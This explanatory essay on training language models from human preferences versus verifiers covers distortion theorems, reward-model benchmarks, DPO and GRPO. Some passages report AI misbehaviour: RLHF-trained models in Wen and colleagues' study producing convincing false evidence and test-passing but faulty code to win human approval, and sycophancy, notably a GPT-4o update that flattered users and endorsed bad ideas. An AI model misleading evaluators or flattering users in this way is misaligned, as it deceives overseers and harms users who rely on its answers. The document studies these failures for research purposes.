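Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal feedback by asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They gathered more than 25,000 judgements from five labellers, who reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. Replacing it with a proper answer was worth 6.34 on the rescaled payment scale. In another pair, replacing an explanation of the term "nuclear family" with a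 more formal one was worth 0.13. An ordinal dataset would record both pairs the same way, as one win for the preferred response.

They then trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the choices alone and another on the amounts. The two gave the preferred response about equally often on new pairs (51.1% and 51.6%). When each pair was weighted by what people would pay, the copy trained on amounts did better (56.7% against 52.8%), though it did worse on pairs that differed only in style. The gains are modest, and the labellers stated amounts without having to pay them, but training on amounts did shift the model's accuracy towards the pairs that people cared about more.

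Other researchers work with the labels that developers already collect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits a statistical model to graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better", and predicts the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. *GOPO* (2026) uses only the ranks of the reward scores during policy training, not their sizes, because annotators supplied only an ordering. It can't recover how much better one response is than another.

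A correctness label is cardinal, because the step from 0 to 1 is the same size on every prompt. A right answer to a riddle and a right answer about a drug dose both earn 1, even though they may not be equally valuable. The average reward is the share of problems solved, which is the right target only if the developer is willing to weight all problems equally.

### What perfect rankings leave out

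Collecting more comparisons, more carefully, may not overcome these difficulties. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, concluded that training can miss the best policy by a wide margin even with unlimited rankings, no labelling errors, fresh labels throughout training, and no disagreement between annotators.

In their model, a pretrained language model already has a set S of "circuits", which are strategies for turning a query into a response. A function φ maps each query to an internal representation, and a function g maps each representation to a choice of circuit, possibly at random. Post-training can change φ and g but cannot add circuits, so it only changes which strategy the language model uses for each query. Each response r to a query q has a utility u(q, r), and the goal is to maximize the average utility. The labeller sees two circuits'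 responses to a query and reports which response has the higher utility.

This picture is based on findings that models can learn to reason from flawed examples, or from reinforcement learning on a single problem. Those findings would be surprising if training had to build the ability from nothing. The picture is still a simplification, and the results don't cover training that creates new strategies. It also depends on the assumption that there are many more queries than circuits or internal representations, so the model can't have a separate plan for each query.

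Suppose the model can't tell three queries apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. The paper gives this example in symbols, and the following numbers satisfy its conditions.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

On each query, the best response gets 2 Borda points, the middle one gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A wins with 4 points, although C has the highest total utility. C is never the best response, but it is nearly as good as A on two queries and much better than A on the third. The earlier result about Borda count treated annotators as the voters. Here the queries are the voters, so even a single annotator with perfect judgement would produce the same outcome.

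Switching to a different voting rule wouldn't solve this. A simple majority would also choose A, since A beats C on two of the three queries. Now suppose C's utility on the first two queries were 0.1 instead of 0.9. Every ranking would stay the same, but C's total would fall to 0.7, and A would be the best choice. An algorithm that receives only rankings can't distinguish these two cases, so it must choose badly in at least one of them.

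### How large the loss can be

Theorem 3.3 in the paper puts a size on the problem. It uses distortion, a term from voting theory for the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility actually achieved. For any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns from noiseless rankings, there is some set of utilities for which

max E[u(q, M*(q))] / E[u(q, M(q))] ≥ Ω(√|S|)

Here M is the trained model, M* ranges over the models that post-training could have produced, E is the average over queries, and |S| is the number of circuits. The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times". Multiplying the number of circuits by 100 multiplies this lower bound by 10. The bound holds even if the circuits' utilities add up to 1 on every query.

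In their proof, Zhao and colleagues choose the utilities after the algorithm has produced its policy. Suppose there are 100 circuits. They divide the queries into groups, say ten, that any trained version of the model can hardly tell apart, and each group ranks a different circuit first. The algorithm takes these rankings and produces a policy. At least one of the ten top-ranked circuits must then have a probability of 10% or less. For the group that ranks this circuit first, they set its utility close to 1 and the utility of every other circuit close to 0. For all other queries, they set the utility of every circuit to about 0.01.

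These utilities are consistent with the rankings the algorithm received. A tenth of all queries need the crucial circuit, and the trained model uses it on at most 10% of those, so its average utility is about 0.01 + 0.009 = 0.019. Always using the circuit would give about 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, nearly six times as much.

This is a rather contrived worst case. The theorem shows that rankings alone can't guarantee a good result, but it doesn't show that a typical RLHF run loses nearly this much.

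### Can noise show how strong a preference is?

A serious objection is that people's mistakes in comparisons contain information about the size of the gap between two responses, because people make more mistakes when the responses are close. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins 73% of the time is 1 point ahead, and one that wins 88% of the time is 2 points ahead. Noiseless labels would then be less informative than noisy ones. Wang, Liu and Jin proved that, under conditions like these, learning from preferences is not much harder than learning from rewards.

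They also showed that the formula for turning gaps in reward into probabilities must be known in advance, since otherwise the best policy can be impossible to identify. The probabilities must also keep changing as the gap grows, which rules out annotators who always choose the better response.

Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify whether real annotators follow such a formula, and that noise is unlikely to be informative when people judge reasoning. They add that even a known formula may not be enough. Their Theorem 3.4 uses a different version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing response i over response j is u_i/(u_i + u_j). The worst-case distortion is then Ω(|S|), which is larger than for noiseless rankings.

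Theorem 3.4 has a worse bound than Theorem 3.3 despite the extra information because it lets some queries matter much more than others, while the utilities in Theorem 3.3 add up to 1 on every query. Under this formula, two responses worth 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same 90% win rate as two responses worth 0.009 and 0.001. The labels therefore don't show which query matters more. The usual formula depends on differences in utility, so it would give win rates of 69% and 50.2%, which would distinguish the two queries.

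Whitfill and Slocum raise a more practical problem. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the win rates are almost the same. Even if the formula were exactly right, a gap of 5 points would give a win rate of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 points would give 99.995%. With the 10-point gap, it would take about 22,000 judgements on average to see one dissenting vote, but real datasets typically have one comparison per pair.

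Noise is also hard to interpret when people differ. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that every user follows the Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a parameter β that sets how sharply choices depend on them. Many repeated choices by one person would reveal that person's utilities. But if each user makes only one comparison, every training method has a worst-case distortion (the ratio of achievable to delivered average utility) of at least about β/2. With β = 5 the exact bound is 2.53, so even the best method might deliver only about 40% of the achievable average utility.

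Gölz and colleagues also found that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β once a limit on drift from the starting model is added. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues later traced this growth to a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those that the starting model tends to write. They proved that when the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. They concluded that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down. I think this is a fair reading of the theory, though "best possible" here means the best that comparisons allow.

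### Adding a few ratings, or allowing ties

A small amount of cardinal feedback can help a lot. Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 3.5, taken from work on voting by Amanatidis and colleagues (2021), shows that a method called Acceptable Range Voting keeps distortion below a fixed constant, however many circuits there are. The number of numerical ratings it needs grows only as log²|S|, so going from a thousand circuits to a million would multiply that number by four. In practice, annotators could flag especially poor responses or say how much better one response is than another. But the ratings would have to reflect true utility, and the researchers leave open how to collect such ratings.

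Another remedy is to tell annotators to call a tie unless one response is significantly better. This works well when responses are either right or wrong, because each response's utility is then either 1 or 0. If one response beats another, the winner must have a utility of 1 and the loser 0. If all the responses to a query tie, they are all right or all wrong, so it doesn't matter which one is chosen.

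Suppose strategy A is right on the first two queries, B only on the third, and C on all three. If tied responses share their Borda points equally, A and C get 1.5 points apiece on each of the first two queries, and B and C get 1.5 apiece on the third. C wins with 4.5 points, against 3 for A and 1.5 for B, in proportion to the number of correct answers. With m strategies, a right answer always gets m/2 more points than a wrong answer to the same query, however many of the strategies are right, so Borda count picks the strategy with the most correct answers.

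Ties are essential here. If annotators had to choose between two correct answers, they might always prefer A's answer to C's on the first two queries because A's is shorter. On the third, they might always prefer C's because A's is wrong. If they also preferred B's answer to C's on the third query, the rankings would be the same as in the original example, and A would win again. A verifier avoids this by giving both correct answers the same reward.

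The remedy also works only when success is all or nothing. In the original example, C's responses were worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. A checker that accepted only perfect answers would mark all three wrong, and C would come last. Marking an essay or a travel plan as right or wrong would also discard information about how good it is.

### The case of backtracking

Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning models have a real strategy like C. These models often backtrack, meaning they stop to recheck or redo a step. The researchers examined DeepSeek-R1's answers to a small set of puzzles and mathematics problems and found that the vast majority of the backtracking was unnecessary. But a model can't easily tell when it has made a mistake, so frequent checking may be sensible overall even if it usually wastes time.

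Suppose a model that backtracks solves 90 of 100 problems, and a more direct one solves 80 of those 90. A verifier would score the backtracking model higher, by 90 to 80. An annotator who always prefers the shorter answer when both are correct would choose the direct model on 80 problems and the backtracking model on 10.

To test whether annotators have such a preference, the researchers took 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a broader benchmark. They generated ten responses to each question with Gemini 2.0 Flash, discarded the wrong ones, and looked among the rest for one answer with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro then served as the annotator, with either instructions closely based on those of Ouyang and colleagues or a short request to pick the better solution. The table shows how often it preferred the answer without backtracking.

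| Test | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest direct answer against longest backtracking answer | Standard | 52% | 78% |
| | Short | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest answer of each kind | Standard | 56% | 72% |
| | Short | 70% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as annotator | Standard | 74% | 72% |
| | Short | 78% | 78% |

The direct answer came out ahead every time, even when the researchers chose the shortest answer of each kind to limit the effect of length. But the samples were probably small. All the percentages fit 27 pairs from LiveBench and 18 from MATH, which would mean that many questions didn't yield a suitable pair. If so, the 56% for LiveBench is 15 pairs against 12, which is close to an even split.

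The annotator was also a language model, and people might choose differently. Its standard instructions were to avoid "overly long or rambling answers", so some of the preference came from the instructions. More importantly, both answers in every pair were correct. This excludes cases in which backtracking catches a mistake, and the standard instructions were to put correctness first in most cases. The experiment therefore supports one half of the argument, that annotators may mark backtracking down when it isn't needed. To find out whether this outweighs the credit backtracking gets when it corrects an answer, researchers would have to include pairs with only one correct answer, and then train a policy on the results.

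## Do human preferences pick out the correct answer?

Both answers in each of those backtracking pairs were correct. When only one answer is correct, comparisons could replace a verifier if people, or reward models trained on their choices, reliably prefer the correct one. Researchers can test this on problems where a verifier has already checked the answers.

### People with a few minutes to decide

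Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test on people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers to questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each answer gave one of two options and an argument for it, and the reader had three minutes, with the passage on the screen, to decide which option was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers took the correct answers about the passages from people who had read them without a time limit, and checked the programs with an average of 34 unit tests per problem.

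Each group judged responses from a model before and after RLHF. For the passages, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of the same task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two anonymous models' responses. For programs, the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest unit tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

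| Task | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong responses that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the responses were barely more correct, but people approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong options, and wrote hard-to-follow programs that passed every test a student thought of but failed others.

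Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute what this shows about ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, leaving about 87% of questions unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. Under these conditions, a policy can learn to make its answers more convincing but not more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer base model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only the Chatbot Arena version and didn't repeat the human study.

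I find this criticism persuasive about the "after" figures. They show what happens when training can reward persuasion but not correctness, which a competent developer would try to avoid. But the "before" figures don't depend on the disputed training, and they are already poor. On the passages, people were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Agreement rates like those discussed earlier can overstate annotators' accuracy, because people who take the same shortcuts make the same mistakes. When the students judged programs, two people's verdicts on a program had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct.

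More recent evidence is thin. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged whether GPT-5's responses to 15 questions from a critical-thinking test were correct. Each response gave an analysis and a conclusion. In seven of them, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong but left the reasoning unchanged. The paper mentions no time limit. Participants recognised correct responses 71–81% of the time, depending on length, but caught the wrong ones only 25% of the time when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. With so few people and questions, these estimates are rough, and some participants may have been approving the reasoning, which was sound. Still, the results fit the general pattern Wen and colleagues found, that people tend to accept what they read.

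Taking the majority vote of more annotators can overcome noise when each annotator is right more often than not. But if each of 11 people independently had a 25% chance of spotting an error, a majority would spot it only about 3% of the time, and adding more people would lower that percentage.

Both studies asked about one response at a time. Comparing two responses may be easier, because an annotator who sees different answers to the same problem can tell that at least one is wrong. On the counting problem, an annotator who sees both 400 and 301 has a reason to check.

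### Reward models against verifiers

Reward models can judge thousands of pairs, so researchers have measured their accuracy much more thoroughly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), that tests the same reward models against both human votes and verifiers. The human half has 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. The other half has 2,555 prompts, taken from five existing benchmarks, with answers that a program can check. For each prompt, one language model wrote 32 responses, and the program marked each right or wrong.

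The team dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right, partly because a rare right answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess. They then paired right responses with wrong ones. The same model wrote both responses in each pair, so they tend to be similar in style, and the errors are ones the model made on its own.

The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, gave the higher score to the correct response in 69% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on competition mathematics (79%) and general knowledge (77%), and worse on short programs (68%), precise instructions (62%) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (59%).

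The same model predicted 66.6% of the human votes, which is much closer to the best possible score than its similar result on correctness. Annotators in the study by Üstün and colleagues agreed with each other only 65–77% of the time. If Arena users are similar, no model could predict their individual votes much more accurately than that. Disagreement between annotators doesn't limit how accurately a model can predict a verifier's verdicts. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares about 20 reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B has the highest scores on both halves of PPE, with 75.1% on correctness and 70.6% on the votes.

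Errors at this rate also matter more when a reward model chooses among many responses. A set of 32 responses is more likely than a set of two to include a correct one, but it's also more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model overrates, and the reward model picks whichever scores highest. Frick and colleagues found that, on the short programs, many reward models' choices got worse as the number of responses grew.

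### Which scores predict what people like after training?

Frick and colleagues also tested whether these accuracies matter for the language model that is eventually trained. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and DPO trained its copy to favour the top-scoring response over another chosen at random. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena for six days without revealing which was which, and collected 12,190 votes.

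Accuracy on the human half of PPE was the best predictor of how well the trained copies did, and the benchmark's overall correlation with their ratings was 0.77. Average accuracy on the correctness half was a good but weaker predictor, and mathematics was the most informative of its five subjects. Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the outcome. A reward model's accuracy in its worst categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weak spot.

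A reward model that is more accurate on correctness doesn't always produce a model that people prefer. InternLM2-20B was slightly more accurate on correctness than InternLM2-7B (63% against 60%), but the copy trained with it got an Arena rating of 1173, against 1204 for the copy trained with InternLM2-7B. The model's rating before this training was 1178.

The experiment covered only nine models. Its outcome was itself a set of human votes, so it shows how to predict popularity but doesn't measure whether the copies gave more correct answers. When the team adjusted the ratings for style, the human half became slightly less predictive while the correctness half stayed the same, which suggests that the votes had partly been predicting a taste for certain kinds of presentation.

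### Taking style out of the comparison

A test of correctness can easily measure something else by accident. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia point out that in the mathematics part of the original RewardBench, the right responses put their answers in a box and the wrong ones put them after the words "# Answer". A reward model could rank those pairs correctly just by scoring boxed answers higher. Three later benchmarks try to prevent this in different ways.

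JudgeBench contains pairs of responses to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one response is correct and the other is plausible but wrong. The same model wrote both (*FastGuide*, 2026), so, as in PPE, a judge has few differences in style to rely on.

RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts, deliberately varies the style of responses. For mathematics and code, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), reference answers and unit tests established which responses were right. For general chat, the benchmark's makers created wrong responses by inserting factual errors into good ones. Each right and wrong response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, which *RM-OPD* (2026) describes as the basis for three separate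 scores. The right response is more elaborate in the easy comparisons, the styles match in the normal ones, and the wrong response is more elaborate in the hard ones.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses new prompts from real users and tests whether a reward model can pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Its labels come from several kinds of check: code confirms whether a response obeyed an instruction such as avoiding the letter u, two language models have to agree on whether a response is factually accurate, and the researchers checked every mathematics item by hand. One of its six parts has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, a reward model has to rate every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets a higher score if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread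 among the right ones. A reward model that rated "red" far above "green" would train a policy to favour red for no good reason.

In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained nine reward models, based on three small language models, entirely on human comparisons from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 preference data. On RM-Bench, the models chose the correct answer in 79–94% of the easy pairs but only 21–44% of the hard ones, where they usually chose the wrong answer because it was longer or better formatted.

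The data can't fully explain the small models' results. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, and it scored 82.4% overall on RM-Bench, compared with at most 71.1% for the small models. A larger model is more likely to detect that an answer is wrong, so it has less need to rely on how the answer looks.

Scores on all three benchmarks have risen quickly. Most of the scores below come from a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a language-model judge a written procedure, checklists and tools such as a program that runs code.

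| Judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 64.9% | 73.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 64.7% | 74.5% | 64.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026), asked directly | 81.1% | 89.8% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B with Skill-RM | 85.0% | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B with Skill-RM and material on each question | 86.0% | 91.5% | 89.7% |

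The material in the last row can include reference answers, constraints and verifier output. It added almost eight points on JudgeBench, far more than on the other two benchmarks. A rival system, OpenRS, scored 93.1% on JudgeBench with the same base model and its own material for each question. These models are fairly small, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

Better preference data doesn't account for all of this progress. Qwen3.5-27B is a general language model, and it can solve a problem itself when asked which of two solutions is right. In Malik and colleagues' results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on mathematics, compared with 77.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, although the Skywork model had the better overall score. A judge that solves the problem and compares answers works much like a verifier. It can replace one when nobody has a reference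 answer, but it makes more errors than a simple answer-matching program and costs more to run.

### Judging writing when nothing is wrong

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models, which can have trouble recognising correct answers when style gives no help, are at least good judges of style. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese ones, ranging from poems and fairy tales to advertisements and eulogies. Twenty language models wrote the texts. The researchers removed any with factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths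 were not too far apart.

Four standard reward models, which output a score directly, chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. General language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Three reward models from the RM-R1 family, which write out their reasoning before they judge, did better, averaging about 65% across both languages. The 81.8% emphasised in the paper is the best score among these three on English texts alone.

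Training specifically to reason about which response is better may have helped the RM-R1 models. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to have helped. Among the general language models, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length, scored 48.1% on English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length, scored 68.7%.

The figures have some problems, but correcting them is unlikely to turn the 52.7% average into a good score. One of the four standard reward models, AceMath-7B, was built to judge mathematics, though leaving it out raises the average only to about 53.6%. Its English scores are also identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The control for length was loose too, since the preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

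Ying and colleagues conclude that preference training mainly teaches reward models to detect objective errors. The other benchmarks make me doubt this. Several of them tested the same standard reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Guessing would score 50% on every row below.

| Test | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| RM-Bench: safe or unsafe handling of a request | 95.7% |
| RM-Bench: right answer in the more elaborate style | 89.0% |
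| RM-Bench: both answers in the same style | 74.7% |
| RM-Bench: wrong answer in the more elaborate style | 46.6% |
| JudgeBench: both answers by the same model | 62.3% |
| PPE: both answers by the same model | 61% |
| WritingPreferenceBench: English | 53.1% |
| WritingPreferenceBench: Chinese | 52.0% |

This model does not detect errors reliably. It is very good at picking the better response when the two look different, as a refusal and a compliant response do, but much worse when they differ in a step of algebra. It probably learned the visible signs that usually accompany a better response, such as detail, layout and a suitable refusal. Those signs work on ordinary pairs of chatbot responses, but they fail when both responses are tidy and one has a mistake, or when both are competent and one is more original.

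### When people prefer agreement

Some qualities that people prefer in a response conflict with correctness. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing their opinions or praising poor work. Suppose someone asks for help with the counting problem and adds that they are fairly sure the answer is 301. They may well rate a response that congratulates them above one that finds the mistake, especially if they never learn that the answer is 400. A verifier would give the congratulatory response a 0. But no program can mark a response down for agreeing when the person with the silent friend writes that the friend is obviously overreacting.

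Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. Wen and colleagues cite this work, along with findings that people approve of assertive and wordy answers, among the reasons to expect human raters to reward flawed ones.

The source of the feedback probably matters. Chandna and colleagues criticise the experiment but accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They treat feedback from paid annotators as importantly different. An annotator usually has no stake in the opinion expressed in a prompt and has instructions to check the facts, while a user is rating a response to their own opinion, essay or side of a quarrel.

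The best-known case of sycophancy followed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. Users had found that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

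Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went by the favourable results. The trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because, like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the responses.

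## How are right and wrong answers turned into training, and what do models learn from them?

People and reward models often fail to pick the correct answer, so it is better to use a verifier where one exists. Developers can pair responses the verifier marks right with ones it marks wrong and train on the pairs as if an annotator had labelled them, or they can use each verdict directly as a reward.

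### Pairing right solutions with wrong ones

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, showed how to build such pairs from a model's own solutions. They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and about 7,500 grade-school word problems from a dataset called GSM8K. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, with step-by-step reasoning and a final answer.
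2. A program compared the final answers with the reference answer and sorted the solutions into right and wrong. It didn't check the reasoning.
3. The program formed ten pairs per problem, each with a right solution as the winner and a wrong one as the loser. After filtering, this left about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.
4. The model trained on these pairs, and the resulting model began the next round.

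Problems with no wrong solutions were left out. To make sure every problem had at least one right solution, the team added the human-written one from the dataset.

Step 4 used a modified form of DPO (Direct Preference Optimization). For each pair, the standard DPO loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the problem, y_w is the winning solution and y_l is the losing one. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes exactly the solution y when given x. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a reference model, here a frozen copy of the policy from the start of the round. σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the function used in the Bradley–Terry model. β sets how much a change in probability counts, and was 0.1 in the GSM8K runs.

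This is the same loss that developers use to train a reward model, except that the score comes from the policy. A solution's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing it to the reference model's. Training widens the gap between the two solutions' scores.

At the start of a round, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training makes the right solution twice as likely and the wrong one half as likely. The loss falls to 0.626. It would fall by the same amount if the right solution became half as likely and the wrong one an eighth as likely. The loss depends only on how the right solution's likelihood changes relative to the wrong one's, so it can improve while the policy becomes less likely to write the right solution.

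Pang and colleagues saw this happen with standard DPO on GSM8K. They therefore added a second term:

L = L_DPO − α log π(y_w | x) / |y_w|

The term grows as the right solution becomes less likely. |y_w| is the solution's length in tokens, and α, which is set to 1, balances the two terms. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH).

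| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Imitating right solutions only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Standard DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with added term, round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

A fourth round on GSM8K added only half a point. Using twice as many pairs in a single round gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds, so generating new solutions with the improved model helped. The team suggests that imitation did worse partly because it made wrong solutions more likely along with right ones.

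These scores come from an old model, and much smaller models now solve most of MATH, but the added term still seems useful. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on right and wrong solutions, and adding the term raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 43.5% to 45.7%. Several other runs without the term improved at first and then collapsed.

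*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that the problem depends on the task. A relative loss is adequate for creative writing, where a response only needs to be better than the alternative. In reasoning, the right answer has to become likely in absolute terms, and making one wrong answer less likely doesn't ensure this, because there are many others.

### Rewarding each answer directly

The direct route uses the verdicts as rewards. Its most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for DeepSeek-R1. The policy answers the same problem several times, the verifier gives each answer 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group:

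A_i = (r_i − mean) / SD

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, the mean and standard deviation (SD) are those of the group's rewards, and A_i is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the policy tries the counting problem eight times and gets the right answer, 400, twice. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages of the two right answers and the six wrong ones sum to zero.

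| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | SD | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so there is no difference for the algorithm to reinforce. The same is true when all eight are wrong. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, and in practice the group contributes nothing.)

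Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update from one problem simplifies to

update = SD × (s_right − s_wrong)

where s_right is the average change to the model's parameters that would make the right answers more likely, and s_wrong is the same for the wrong answers. The standard deviation therefore determines how strongly each problem affects the model, with the largest effect when half the answers are right. The result is exact for rewards of 0 and 1 at the first step after sampling, leaving aside the penalty for drift and GRPO's limit on the size of each change.

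If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the answers in a group of eight are all correct or all wrong with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is about 10% for a problem the policy solves a quarter of the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with records of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would teach the model nothing, and with groups of 64, 17% still would.

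DAPO and Dr. GRPO are two well-known variants of GRPO. DAPO replaces any group whose answers are all right or all wrong. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which makes the update proportional to the square of the standard deviation and so puts less weight on very hard and very easy problems. In a simulation in which a single parameter represented the model's ability on each problem, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. DAPO learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

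GRPO can produce large gains. In *DaGRPO* (2025), it raised a Qwen2.5-Math model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 19.4% to 44.1%. The advantage applies to every token of an answer, so a right answer's false starts get the same reinforcement as its good steps. (Some methods score individual steps instead.)

### What each route keeps of the verdicts

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO and DPO both push the model from the wrong answer towards the right one in each pair, and differ only in how much weight each pair gets. GRPO weights all pairs from a group equally, while DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy doesn't yet separate well.

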